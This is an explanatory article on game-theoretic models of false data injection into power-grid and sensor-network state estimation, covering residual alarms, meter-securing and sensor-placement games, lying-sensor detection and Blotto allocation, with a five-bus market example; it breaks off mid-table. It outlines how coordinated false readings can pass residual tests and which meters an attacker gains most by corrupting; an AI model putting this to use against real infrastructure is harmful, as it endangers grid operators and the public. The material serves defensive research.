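# Zero-sum games over which meters to attack and which to protect in monitored physical systems

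## Meter readings, alarms and matrix games

Power grids, water networks and other large physical systems have meters that measure quantities such as the power flowing in a line or the water flowing in a pipe. A control centre uses the readings to decide what to do next, so an attacker who alters some of them can mislead the control centre. The owner of a large system can rarely afford to secure every meter. Researchers in control engineering and game theory model this conflict as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. The attacker chooses which meters to corrupt, the defender chooses which to protect, and the payoff measures the damage.

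The model combines state estimation, the calculation of a system's state from its meter readings, with the theory of zero-sum games. State estimation dates from the late 1960s, and the theory of zero-sum games goes back to a 1928 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann.

### From readings to an estimate

The state of a system is a list of numbers from which an engineer can calculate everything else of interest. In a power grid, some of these numbers are phase angles, which are hard to measure directly. The voltage alternates, and the phase angle at a bus (a junction where lines, generators or customers connect) gives the timing of that alternation relative to a reference bus. State estimation infers the angles from noisy readings of other quantities, mostly power flows. Cooper, Bretas and Meyn (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation*, credit the method to Schweppe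 and expect it to stay central to grid control.

PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, takes in data from hundreds of thousands of points every four seconds, according to its *Markets & Operations* page. Under its *Manual 01* (2025), PJM must assess the condition of the whole system at least once every 30 minutes. In the same manual, PJM warns member companies that a single scan accidentally filled with zeros or other bad values can set off a mass of alarms and disrupt the state estimator.

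Work on attacks usually starts from a linear approximation. Esmalifalak, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Bad Data Injection Attack and Defense in Electricity Market using Game Theory*, use the standard one. If the angles at neighbouring buses differ only a little and voltages stay near their nominal size, the power flowing from bus i to bus j is roughly (θᵢ − θⱼ)/Xᵢⱼ, where Xᵢⱼ is the line's reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Stack the m readings in a list z and the n unknown angles in a list θ, and the model becomes

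z = Hθ + e.

Each row of the matrix H gives the dependence of one meter's reading on the angles. The last term, e, is measurement noise, which the model assumes is Gaussian with mean zero and a known covariance matrix R. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) gives an example of a small grid with six meters and four unknown angles. One row of its H is (1, 0, −1, 0), so that meter's reading is the first unknown angle minus the third, plus noise.

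Because of the noise, no choice of four angles will match all six readings exactly. Weighted least squares picks the angles that come closest, in the sense of making

J(θ) = (z − Hθ)ᵀR⁻¹(z − Hθ)

as small as possible. This is the sum of squared mismatches, with accurate meters counting for more than sloppy ones. The minimising value has a closed form,

θ̂ = (HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹HᵀR⁻¹z,

provided that H has rank n. In plain terms, the readings must carry enough independent information to fix all n unknowns, and that takes at least n meters. The other m − n are spare, and without spare meters there is no way to check for errors. (Control rooms commonly use a fuller, nonlinear model and linearise it around the current estimate. The reasoning is the same.)

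Suppose two meters measure the flow in the same pipe. The first reads 10 with an error variance of 1, and the second reads 12 with an error variance of 4. Weighted least squares gives the first reading four times the weight of the second, so the estimated flow is 10.4. The residuals are the readings minus the estimate, −0.4 and 1.6. In general, the residual vector is r = z − Hθ̂.

A residual test raises an alarm when r is too large. Bi and Zhang compare the length of r with a threshold, while Esmalifalak and colleagues compare its largest entry with one. Cooper and colleagues describe the two standard statistical versions. The chi-squared test uses the weighted sum of squares J(θ̂), which follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom when the errors are pure Gaussian noise, so the defender can choose a false-alarm rate and look up the threshold. The largest normalised residual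 test divides each residual by its standard deviation and examines the largest result. Oracle's *Bad Data Detection*, a documentation page for grid software, describes a default procedure that runs a chi-squared test on all the readings together, then checks each meter if that test fails. According to *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026), residual tests remain a common first line of defence, with a threshold that follows the three-standard-deviation rule.

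In the pipe example, J(θ̂) is 0.8. With one degree of freedom and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the threshold is 3.84, so the alarm does not sound. If the second meter instead reads 20, the estimate moves to 12, J(θ̂) rises to 20, and the alarm sounds. Because the two normalised residuals are equal, at about 4.5 each, the defender can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault. A third meter on the pipe would usually identify the faulty one. With only one meter, the residual would be zero whatever the reading.

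The thresholds are reliable only if the noise model is accurate. Cooper and colleagues cite measured errors in synchronised grid sensors that have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution. Under such noise, a standard threshold that assumes Gaussian errors no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate.

### Why the alarm is not enough

All these tests compare the readings with a model fitted to the same readings. They detect broken meters well because independent faults seldom produce errors that are consistent with one another. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* that an attacker can coordinate false readings to fit the model, so that they pass the residual test and the control centre accepts a wrong estimate. A stricter threshold helps little against such an attack and mostly causes more false alarms.

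Readings that the attacker cannot change help detect false data. Bi and Zhang list guards, video monitoring and tamper-proof communications as ways to secure a meter. For the linear model, Bobba and colleagues (2010) proved in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that protecting a "basic" set of measurements is necessary and sufficient for detecting these attacks. A basic set is a smallest set of meters whose readings determine the whole state. Bi and Zhang point out that such a set contains as many meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred in a large grid.

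Few defenders can pay that at once, and even those who can will need a long time to install the equipment. Bi and Zhang therefore study partial protection. They prove that a set of secured meters defends a chosen group of state variables exactly when those meters alone determine that group. Finding the cheapest such set is NP-hard, so exact methods can become impractically slow as the grid grows. Their approximate method took seconds on a 300-bus test grid where an exact one might have taken days. They also warn that securing many meters can still leave most of the state exposed if the meters are badly chosen.

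Choosing which meters to protect turns from an ordinary optimisation problem into a game when the defender lacks the resources to block every undetected attack worth worrying about. The attacker then chooses among the attacks that remain possible, so the best meter to protect next depends on where the attacker will strike, which in turn depends on which meters the attacker expects to be protected. Esmalifalak and colleagues start from the fact that neither side can cover all the measurements. They model the conflict as a zero-sum game and test it on a five-bus electricity market.

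### Zero-sum games as matrices

The simplest zero-sum game is a table of numbers, called the payoff matrix A. In the definition given in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022), one player chooses a row i, the other simultaneously chooses a column j, and the column player pays the row player the entry aᵢⱼ. Here the attacker chooses the row and wants a large entry, and the defender chooses the column and wants a small one. Each row or column is a pure strategy. The choices count as simultaneous, even if they happen at different times, as long as each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. This condition does not hold in leader-follower games.

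A cautious attacker can look along each row for its smallest entry and pick the row where that minimum is largest. This guarantees a gain of at least maxᵢ minⱼ aᵢⱼ. A cautious defender can look down each column for its largest entry and pick the column where that maximum is smallest, which caps the loss at minⱼ maxᵢ aᵢⱼ. The attacker's guarantee can never exceed the defender's cap:

maxᵢ minⱼ aᵢⱼ ≤ minⱼ maxᵢ aᵢⱼ.

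The entry where any row and any column cross is at least as large as the row's minimum and at most as large as the column's maximum. Every row minimum is therefore less than or equal to every column maximum, so the largest row minimum is less than or equal to the smallest column maximum.

When the two sides of the inequality are equal, the game has a saddle point in pure strategies, which is an entry that is both the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Karlin and Peres (2017), in *Game Theory, Alive*, give a two-by-two example with rows (2, 3) and (1, 0), where the entry 2 is the saddle point. If the row player switches rows, the gain falls to 1, and if the column player switches columns, the loss rises to 3. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A game may have several saddle points, but they all give the same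 payoff.

### Two meters and one guard

Most matrices have no saddle point in pure strategies, as a small security problem with two meters illustrates. The attacker can corrupt one meter and the defender can protect one. An attack on a protected meter achieves nothing. If the attacked meter is unprotected, the defender loses 1 for meter 1 and 2 for meter 2.

| Attacker's gain | Defender protects meter 1 | Defender protects meter 2 |
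|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits meter 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker hits meter 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the defender always protects meter 2, the more valuable one, the attacker hits meter 1 and gains 1. The defender would then rather protect meter 1, but the attacker would respond by hitting meter 2 and gaining 2, so the defender would want to switch back. In each of the four cells, one player has a reason to switch. Both row minima are 0 and the column maxima are 2 and 1, so the attacker can guarantee a gain of at least 0, while the defender can guarantee only a loss of at most 1.

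Randomising closes the gap. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. If p lists the attacker's probabilities and q the defender's, the expected payoff is pᵀAq. Suppose the defender protects meter 2 with probability q₂ and meter 1 with probability q₁ = 1 − q₂. Attacking meter 1 succeeds only when the defender protects meter 2, so its expected payoff is q₂. The expected payoff from attacking meter 2 is 2q₁. The defender wants to minimise the larger of these two numbers. Since one rises as the other falls, the larger is smallest when they are equal, at q₂ = 2/3 and q₁ = 1/3. Either attack then has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is better for the defender than the loss of 1 under the best fixed choice.

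The attacker can reason the same way. Let p₁ be the probability of attacking meter 1. The attacker's expected gain is 2(1 − p₁) if the guard is at meter 1 and p₁ if the guard is at meter 2. These are equal at p₁ = 2/3, which gives the attacker an expected gain of 2/3 whatever the defender does. The defender can hold the expected loss to the same amount, so neither side gains by deviating, and 2/3 is the value of the game. Karlin and Peres solve an equivalent game in which one player hides one coin in the left hand or two in the right and the other picks a hand. The optimal probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3.

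The defender usually protects the meter where a successful attack would do more damage, and the attacker usually targets the other one. Ranking the meters by how often they are attacked would therefore reverse their order of importance. If a successful attack causes a loss of a at meter 1 and b at meter 2, the defender protects meter 2 with probability b/(a + b), the attacker targets it with probability a/(a + b), and the value of the game is ab/(a + b). With a = 1, raising b from 2 to 10 reduces the probability of an attack on meter 2 from 1/3 to 1/11, because the defender then protects it with probability 10/11.

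The defender does not have to keep the probabilities secret, only the choice drawn from them, as von Stengel notes. An attacker who knows the probabilities still expects no more than 2/3, but can do much better after seeing which meter is guarded. A mixed strategy therefore fits defenses that can move from meter to meter, such as patrols or monitoring. Esmalifalak and colleagues interpret their equilibrium as the proportion of time each side spends on each measurement. A tamper-proof cabinet bolted to one meter is closer to a pure strategy because it stays where it is.

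### The minimax theorem and linear programming

The happy ending of the two-meter game is no accident. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies whenever each player has finitely many pure strategies and every payoff is a finite number. For every such game there is a number V with

max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = V = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq.

The inequality between the pure guarantees becomes an equality once both players may randomise, and V is the value of the game. Strategies p\* and q\* that achieve this value form a saddle point among the mixed strategies: pᵀAq\* ≤ p\*ᵀAq\* ≤ p\*ᵀAq for all p and q. Raghavan recounts in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* that the mathematician Émile Borel had earlier suspected that some games might lack a value even with randomising.

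Without the finiteness condition, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a positive whole number, and whoever names the lower number pays the other a dollar. Any number loses to a bigger one, so the game has no equilibrium, pure or mixed. Neither player can guarantee a result better than losing a dollar. Players choosing which meters to attack or protect always have finitely many options. But if the attacker also picks the size of a false reading, there is a continuum of strategies, and showing that an equilibrium exists takes a further argument. Karlin and Peres give one sufficient condition, roughly that the payoff varies continuously over strategy sets that are closed and bounded.

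The calculation above set the payoffs of both attacks equal, but equating the payoffs of all attacks can fail in larger games. In equilibrium, every pure strategy that a player uses must give the same expected payoff against the opponent's mix, while a strategy the player never uses may do worse. If we add a third meter to the example, where an unprotected hit causes a loss of only 0.5, the defender can keep the old strategy of always guarding meter 1 or meter 2. Hitting the new meter then gives the attacker 0.5 for certain, which is less than the 2/3 expected from hitting either of the others, so the attacker ignores it and the value of the game stays at 2/3. Setting all three payoffs equal would require protecting the new meter with probability −1/7, which is impossible.

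Working out by hand which strategies belong in the mix soon becomes impractical. Linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, does it automatically. The defender's problem is to

minimise v subject to Aq ≤ v**1**, q ≥ **0**, and probabilities in q that sum to 1,

where **1** and **0** are columns of ones and zeros. Each row of Aq ≤ v**1** is one possible attack, and the constraint keeps its expected gain at or below v. For the two meters the constraints are just q₂ ≤ v and 2q₁ ≤ v, with q₁ + q₂ = 1, and the solution is v = 2/3. The attacker solves a mirror-image problem, maximising a guaranteed gain u subject to pᵀA ≥ u**1**ᵀ. In the language of linear programming it is the dual of the defender's problem, and the duality theorem says that both have the same optimal value. As von Stengel explains, this is itself a proof of the minimax theorem.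 He also shows that adding the same constant to every entry of A shifts the value by that constant and leaves the optimal strategies alone, so a cost that the defender bears in every outcome has no effect on which meters to protect.

A linear program of this kind solves any finite matrix game, but the matrix can be too large to write down because it needs a column for every set of meters the defender might protect. If the defender can secure 10 meters out of 100, the matrix has about 17 trillion columns.

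## How a detection problem becomes a game of choosing meters

The payoff matrix depends on which meters each side can choose from, how many it can choose, and what it knows when it chooses. In the five-bus electricity market of Esmalifalak and colleagues, only four of the grid's 11 measurements are insecure. The attacker can corrupt two of the four and the defender can secure two. There are six ways to pick two meters from four, so the matrix has six rows and six columns. If the two sides pick one meter in common, the attacker still corrupts its other meter, and the payoff counts only that one.

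The number of ways to choose k meters from n is "n choose k", or n!/(k!(n − k)!). With 100 meters, a defender who can secure one has 100 choices, one who can secure two has 4,950, and one who can secure five has about 75 million. Increasing the budget usually enlarges the matrix faster than adding meters to the list. Doubling the budget from five secured meters to ten multiplies the number of choices by about 230,000, while then doubling the list to 200 meters multiplies it by about 1,300.

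Both players know the list, both budgets and every entry of the payoff matrix, but neither sees the other's pick before choosing. Esmalifalak and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows H, the matrix that relates meter readings to phase angles, but not the generators' submitted prices or output limits. The attacker therefore tries to shift the estimated flow on one chosen line, which makes a profitable price change more likely. The payoff is that shift in estimated flow.

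### Securing meters or placing sensors

In this meter-securing game, the attacker and defender choose from the same list of meters. Other papers use nearly the same terms for different games, so a theorem about one game may not hold for another.

In *A Network Monitoring Game with Heterogeneous Component Criticality Levels* (Milošević, Dahan and colleagues, 2019), the attacker and defender choose from different lists. The attacker chooses one network component to disturb, and the defender chooses up to b locations for sensors. A sensor's location determines which components it monitors. If no sensor monitors the attacked component, the defender loses an amount that depends on how critical the component is. Otherwise the loss is zero.

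The paper's example has seven components and four possible places for sensors. A sensor at place 1 monitors components 1 and 2, one at place 2 monitors components 2 and 3, one at place 3 monitors components 3 to 7, and one at place 4 monitors only component 5. With two sensors, the defender can use places 1 and 3 and monitor everything, so the attacker gains nothing. With one sensor, some components always go unmonitored, so the outcome depends on what both players choose. The defender then never has a reason to choose place 4 over place 3, which covers component 5 and four others.

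The two lists also grow at different rates. The attacker has one choice per component, so doubling the network doubles the attacker's options. The defender chooses a set of places, and the number of possible sets grows much faster, as described above. Milošević and colleagues let the defender use fewer than b sensors, but the defender may as well use them all, because adding a sensor never stops another from detecting an attack.

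In the meter-securing game, the attacker can't compromise a secured meter, so an attack on two meters can succeed on one and fail on the other. In the sensor-placement game, the attacker can strike anywhere, but the sensors reveal some attacks. An attack in this game either goes undetected or fails completely.

### When some of the sensors lie

Sometimes the defender can neither secure nor place sensors. The attacker already controls some of them, and the defender, who does not know which, can only choose how to combine their reports. *Detection in Adversarial Environments* (Vamvoudakis, Hespanha and colleagues, 2014) models this as a zero-sum game. Hespanha's *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security* gives a tutorial account of the results.

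The defender must decide between two states, say 0 for normal and 1 for trouble. Each of N sensors reports 0 or 1, and honest sensors all err with the same small probability. With some probability, an attacker controls what M of the sensors report. The attacker knows the true state but not the honest sensors' reports. The payoff is the probability that the defender decides wrongly.

Since the sensors are equally reliable and any of them could be compromised, only the number of 1s matters. A pure strategy for the defender is a rule that assigns a decision to every count from 0 to N, so there are 2^(N+1) rules. With five sensors, that makes 64 rules, compared with about 4 billion if the defender treated each of the 32 patterns of reports separately. The attacker chooses how many of the M compromised sensors report 0 when the truth is 0 and how many when it is 1, which gives (M + 1)² policies.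 An earlier paper by Vamvoudakis, Hespanha and colleagues, *Adversarial detection as a zero-sum game*, also uses this symmetry between sensors.

Suppose there are three sensors, the attacker controls one of them, and the other two each err 10 per cent of the time. The two possibilities are equally likely. The defender has 16 rules, but two of them are enough for an equilibrium. One is to follow the majority. The other, which Hespanha calls the no-consensus rule, is to follow the majority unless all three sensors agree, in which case the defender decides the opposite of what they report. The attacker also needs only two policies, which are to make the controlled sensor report falsely or to make it report truthfully.

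| Probability of a wrong decision | Defender follows the majority | Defender uses the no-consensus rule |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled sensor lies | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Controlled sensor tells the truth | 0.01 | 0.82 |

If the attacker always falsifies the controlled sensor's report, three matching reports mean that both honest sensors are wrong, so the defender should reject a unanimous report. But if the defender always did so, the attacker would switch to sending true reports, and the defender would be wrong 82 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, the attacker falsifies the report with probability 0.99, the defender follows the majority with probability 0.78, and the decision is wrong about 19 per cent of the time.

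This oddity almost disappears when an attack is not certain. Under Hespanha's formula, the defender with the same three sensors should follow the majority every time unless the probability of an attack exceeds about 98.6 per cent. As he points out, this is convenient because the defender will rarely know this probability. The defender only needs to know whether it is above the threshold.

The attack reduces the defender's accuracy far more than it changes the defender's rule. If each of N sensors has error probability p and the attacker controls M of them, the equilibrium probability of a wrong decision scales as p^((N+1−2M)/2). Without an attack, a wrong decision requires a majority of the sensors to err, so the exponent is (N + 1)/2. Each sensor the attacker controls therefore has the same effect as removing two honest sensors, because it no longer helps and it cancels an honest sensor's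 report. Eleven sensors, two of them controlled by the attacker, are roughly as accurate as seven honest sensors.

Vamvoudakis and colleagues give an explicit formula for the optimal rule only when the number of sensors is below roughly 2/p, or 20 sensors at an error rate of 10 per cent. For larger numbers, they approximate the count of 1s by a Gaussian variable and solve that game instead. The solution is to decide 1 whenever the number of sensors reporting 1 reaches a fixed threshold. This rule is not exactly optimal in the original game, but Hespanha gives an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(N − M). With many sensors, the defender therefore loses very little by using this fixed rule instead of randomising.

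*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (Kallas, 2025) gives the defender more evidence by having the sensors report on several states in a row before the defender decides about all of them together. The defender can then suspect a sensor that keeps disagreeing with the rest. The attacker, who does not know the true states here, chooses the probability that each sensor it controls flips its own finding. The defender has to guess that probability and then uses the decision rule that would be optimal if the guess were right.

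Flipping every report does the most damage as long as the defender can't tell which sensors are compromised. Once the defender can identify them, this attack stops working, because the defender can reverse their reports and learn as much as it would from uncompromised ones. Flipping half of the reports at random makes them uninformative even then. Kallas simulated the game with 20 sensors, four states, a 10 per cent error rate and flipping probabilities from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

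| What the defender knows about the number of liars | Attacker's flipping probability in equilibrium | Probability of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 6 | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Exactly 8 | 1 (82% of the time) or 0.5 (18%) | 0.004 |
| Exactly 9 | 1 | 0.055 |
| 6 on average | 1 | 0.035 |
| 8 on average | 1 | 0.19 |
| 9 on average | 1 | 0.33 |
| Fewer than 10 | 1 | 0.021 |
| Fewer than 7 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |

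Most of these games have an equilibrium in pure strategies, but the game with exactly eight liars does not. In that game, the attacker's aim of pushing the defender towards a wrong answer conflicts with the aim of giving away no information. With ten states instead of four, the defender can identify liars more easily, and the games with exactly nine liars and with fewer than ten liars also have no pure equilibrium.

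Kallas also studies a cruder defender who throws out the reports of suspicious sensors and takes a vote among the rest. Against this defender, the attacker does best by always flipping the reports of the sensors it controls, even though this makes those sensors easier to spot. When the attacker controls 46 of 100 sensors, the defender errs 20 per cent of the time if it identifies suspicious sensors by counting disagreements, and 14 per cent of the time if it uses a finer, probability-based score. Kallas argues that throwing out reports is wasteful because reports from a known compromised sensor still carry information.

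The placement games can also be combined with the games in which some sensors report false readings. In *Secure Detection*, Ren and Mo choose which sensors to deploy within a budget when an attacker may later take over some of them. For any given deployment, they find an equilibrium between the detection rule and the attack, and use that equilibrium to measure how good the deployment is.

### Spreading a budget instead of picking a set

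All the games so far treat a meter as either protected or unprotected. In a Colonel Blotto game, two colonels divide their troops among several battlefields, and whoever sends more troops to one wins it. *Colonel Blotto Game for Secure State Estimation in Interdependent Critical Infrastructure* (Ferdowsi, Saad and Mandayam, 2017) applies this to a city's linked power, gas and water networks. Each battlefield is a cluster of sensors that send data through the same local node. The defender puts effort into encryption, monitoring or physical protection, and the attacker puts effort into breaking it. Whoever puts more effort into a cluster wins its value, which reflects the estimation error that false data from the cluster could cause without setting off the alarm.

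Suppose the defender has the larger budget, and let N be the number of clusters. If the defender's budget is more than N times the attacker's, the defender can put more than the attacker's whole budget on every cluster and win them all. If it is less than N times the attacker's, no pure equilibrium exists, because one side can always do better by changing its allocation. The defender can beat any fixed attack on every cluster. But any fixed defence leaves at least one cluster with less than the attacker's whole budget, and the attacker can win that cluster by putting everything there.

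Ferdowsi and colleagues start their search for a mixed equilibrium with a related but easier game, the General Lotto game. Every allocation in a Blotto game has to fit the budget, but in a Lotto game only the average has to, so a defender with a budget of 6 could spend 12 half the time and nothing the other half. The Lotto rule suits work paid for monthly, such as analysts' hours, better than a fixed stock of equipment.

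In their simulations, a defender who randomises has an estimation error at least 50 per cent lower than one who does not. That benchmark is easy to beat, because the attacker in a Blotto game can exploit a fixed allocation. Their finding that the defender should protect the three networks as one system may be more useful in practice. In their example, a rise in demand at one generator changes conditions in a gas pipeline and a water pipeline, so a defender who sets a separate budget for each network overlooks part of a sensor's value.

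*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) relaxes another assumption, that all the defender's resources are of one kind. It gives the defender several kinds of resource and a table of weights for how well each works against each type of attack. Its battlefields are types of attack on a single system, such as phishing or ransomware, rather than meters, so the model applies to meter protection only by analogy. Its payoff is also harsher than that of Ferdowsi and colleagues, who add up the clusters lost, because the defender loses everything if a single battlefield is breached.

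For two types of attack, they find the exact value of the game when the defender has a specialist resource that works only against type 1 and a flexible one that works against both. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the attacker's budgets, X₁ the specialist resource and X₂ the flexible one. The defender sends a share s of the flexible resource to help against type 1, where each unit is worth w₁, and the rest against type 2, where each unit is worth w₂. The attacker's relative strength is then

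α = Y₁/(X₁ + s·w₁·X₂) + Y₂/((1 − s)·w₂·X₂),

and the defender picks s to make it as small as possible. The defender's chance of holding out is 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger.

In an example with the paper's attack budgets of 3 and 1, and weights of 0.8 and 1, the defender has 2 units of the specialist resource and 6 of the flexible one. If the flexible resource could work only against type 2, α would be 1.67 and the defender would hold out 30 per cent of the time. Using about half of it against type 1 lowers α to about 1.01 and raises the chance to 49 per cent. For more than two types, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn prove only an upper and a lower bound on the value. In a test with five types, the two bounds never differed by more than 3 × 10⁻⁸, which suggests that they coincide in general, but this remains unproven.

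### Perfect protection, known budgets and a single attacker

"Protected" means something different in each of these games.

| Game | Attacker chooses | Defender chooses | What protection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter-securing | Meters to corrupt | Meters to secure | The attacker cannot alter the reading |
| Sensor-placement | A component to disturb | Places for trusted sensors | A sensor detects the attack and the loss is zero |
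| Lying-sensor | What the controlled sensors report | A rule for combining reports | Nothing: honest sensors exist, but the defender cannot tell which they are |
| Blotto and Lotto | Effort on each target | Effort on each target | The defender has spent at least as much as the attacker, or more |

Esmalifalak and colleagues treat protection as perfect because they have in mind measurements the attacker cannot reach, such as those backed by phasor measurement units, which measure phase angles directly. Milošević and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the sensors and that the defender, once alerted, can respond and limit the damage. That argument does not fully justify setting the loss to zero, because a response takes time and a burst pipe leaks in the meantime. Some later models use sensors that detect an attack only with a certain probability.

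Blotto games drop the assumption that protection is unbreakable, and Ferdowsi and colleagues say that their game can represent encryption, attack-detection filters or physical protection. However, a player who allocates slightly more resources to a cluster than the other player wins all of it. This rule describes a siege better than it describes encryption, where a key is either long enough or not.

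The assumption that budgets are common knowledge is harder to justify. There are good reasons to assume that budgets are limited. Ferdowsi and colleagues point out that the defender has limited computing power, bandwidth and money, and that the attacker needs to process data and sometimes to be near the sensors. But the defender cannot work out from this how large the attacker's budget is. In *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors* (2019), the defender knows how many sensors are "Byzantine", the field's word for sensors that may report anything, but not which ones. This assumption is common but odd, since it is not obvious how a defender would learn the number of corrupt sensors without identifying some of them.

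In Kallas's results, the error probability is about 0.0004 when the defender knows that exactly six of the 20 sensors give false reports. When six is only the average, it is 0.035, some 90 times higher. Part of the gap arises because the number of false reports can then be much larger than six. If each sensor independently gives a false report with probability 0.3, there is about a 5 per cent chance that ten or more do, and no rule works well in that case. Kallas and Hespanha both regard half the sensors as a natural limit for this reason. A defender who assumes that fewer than half the reports are false loses little, because the reports are of no use past that point.

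Miscounting the lying sensors does less harm in one respect in Hespanha's game. The majority rule is optimal over a wide range of conditions, so a defender with the wrong count will often still use the right rule. However, the defender will misjudge how well the rule will work. By the scaling formula above, one more liar than expected multiplies the error probability by roughly 1/p, or about a hundred when honest sensors err 1 per cent of the time.

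Treating several attackers as one is the easiest of the three assumptions to justify. Esmalifalak and colleagues call it the worst case because attackers do more harm when they cooperate. Kallas likewise treats all the lying sensors as a single player. A coalition can always copy what its members would have done separately, so a defence that limits the damage from the coalition also limits the damage from the same attackers acting alone. This holds as long as the coalition's budget covers everything its members could spend and the payoff is the total damage to the defender. Assuming a single attacker can also be too pessimistic. In an electricity market, one attacker may profit when a line becomes congested and another when the congestion clears, so their false readings would partly cancel out.

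## Payoffs that measure physical damage

To fill in a payoff matrix, take one choice by the attacker and one by the defender, strike the protected meters out of the attack, and work out what the remaining false readings do to the system or to the control centre's picture of it. That number goes in the cell. If S is the set of meters the attacker picks, D the set the defender protects, and f(T) the damage from corrupting exactly the meters in T, the entry is

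a(D, S) = f(S ∖ D),

where S ∖ D means the meters in S that are not in D. If the defender has protected everything the attacker picked, no false readings remain and the entry is 0.

Many cells in the matrix leave the same attacked meters unprotected, so the damage for those cells needs to be calculated only once. If the attacker and defender each pick two of 100 meters, the matrix has about 24.5 million cells, but filling it takes only 5,050 damage calculations, one for each of the 100 single meters and 4,950 pairs. Choosing the damage measure f is the hard part. Researchers have used the shift in an estimated power flow, the error in an estimated state, the demand a grid has to cut off, operating costs and hours lost in traffic. The choice can change which meters the defender should protect.

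### The five-bus electricity market

The market study by Esmalifalak and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2012 and published in a journal in 2013, uses a slightly modified version of a standard five-bus test system named after PJM. The damage f is the change, in megawatts, in the estimated flow on the line between buses 5 and 4. That line can carry 240 MW, and the day-ahead schedule already uses all of it.

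The four insecure meters are numbers 1, 4, 5 and 10. An attacker who corrupts only meter 5 can shift the estimate by 3.14 MW without setting off the alarm. The shift is 2.81 MW for meter 10, 1.28 MW for meter 1 and 1.17 MW for meter 4. Each side picks two meters. In Esmalifalak and colleagues' table, the rows are the defender's choices and the columns are the attacker's, the reverse of the earlier two-meter table. The entries are still the attacker's gain.

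| Defender protects | Attacker corrupts 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 10 | 4, 5 | 4, 10 | 5, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0 | 3.14 | 2.81 | 3.14 | 2.81 | 4.84 |
| 1, 5 | 1.17 | 0 | 2.81 | 1.17 | 5.00 | 2.81 |
| 1, 10 | 1.17 | 3.14 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 3.14 |
| 4, 5 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 4.43 | 0 | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| 4, 10 | 1.28 | 5.35 | 1.28 | 3.14 | 0 | 3.14 |
| 5, 10 | 3.21 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |

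If the defender protects meters 1 and 5 and the attacker targets meters 5 and 10, only meter 10 stays corrupted, so the payoff is 2.81. Against the same defense, attacking meters 4 and 10 gains 5.00 because neither is protected.

Attacking two meters together can do more or less damage than the sum of attacking each alone. The separate effects of meters 1 and 4 add up to a 2.45 MW shift in the estimate, but attacking both shifts it by 3.21 MW. Four of the other pairs also do more damage than their separate effects combined, while meters 5 and 10 do less (4.84 MW against 5.95 MW). Adding up one fixed weight per meter therefore could not reproduce this table. Milošević and colleagues give each component a single criticality weight, but they avoid this problem because their attacker can hit only one component.

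The damage also depends on how large a false reading the residual test allows at a meter, not only on how strongly that meter's reading affects the estimate. Of the four meters, meter 10 has the weakest effect per megawatt, but the test allows a larger false reading there, so corrupting it does more than twice the damage of corrupting meter 1.

Esmalifalak and colleagues in effect assume that the attacker learns which meter was blocked before choosing a false reading for the other, which favors the attacker. Whenever meter 1 is the only corrupted meter left, the entry is 1.28, the most damage meter 1 can do alone, whichever partner the defender blocked. An attacker who had prepared two readings to support each other, and then lost one, would do no better and might trigger the alarm. The value of the game against such an attacker could be somewhat lower than the value calculated from the published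 numbers.

If the defender must choose one fixed pair of meters to protect, the best choice is 5 and 10. The attacker's best reply is then to corrupt meters 1 and 4, for 3.21 MW, whereas the best reply to any other fixed pair yields at least 4.43 MW. No fixed attack guarantees the attacker any damage, because every column contains a 0 in the row where the defender protects the attacked pair. The largest column minimum is therefore 0, which differs from 3.21, so the game has no saddle point in pure strategies.

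Linear programming gives these mixed strategies:

| Pair of meters | Probability the defender protects it | Probability the attacker corrupts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 1, 5 | 0.094 | 0 |
| 1, 10 | 0.260 | 0.038 |
| 4, 5 | 0.262 | 0.036 |
| 4, 10 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| 5, 10 | 0.350 | 0.333 |

The value of the game equals the expected gain from any pair the attacker uses. Corrupting 1 and 4, for example, gains 1.17 MW when the defender protects 1 and 5 or 1 and 10, 1.28 MW when the defender protects 4 and 5 or 4 and 10, and 3.21 MW when the defender protects 5 and 10. The average of these gains, weighted by the defender's probabilities, is about 1.92 MW. The attacker's other four pairs give the same figure to within rounding. Randomising cuts the defender's worst-case expected loss by 40 per cent, from 3.21 MW to 1.92 MW.

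The attacker never attacks meters 1 and 5 together, although that pair has the largest entry in the table. The defender leaves both open only when protecting 4 and 10, which happens 3.5 per cent of the time, so attacking the pair would gain an expected 1.79 MW at most. The defender never protects 1 and 4 together, even though the attacker chooses that pair more than half the time, because doing so would leave both 5 and 10 open and raise the expected loss to 1.94 MW.

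The probability that a side picks a given meter is the sum of the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it. Each side picks two meters, so each column of these probabilities adds up to 2.

| Meter | Shift if corrupted alone (MW) | Protection probability | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
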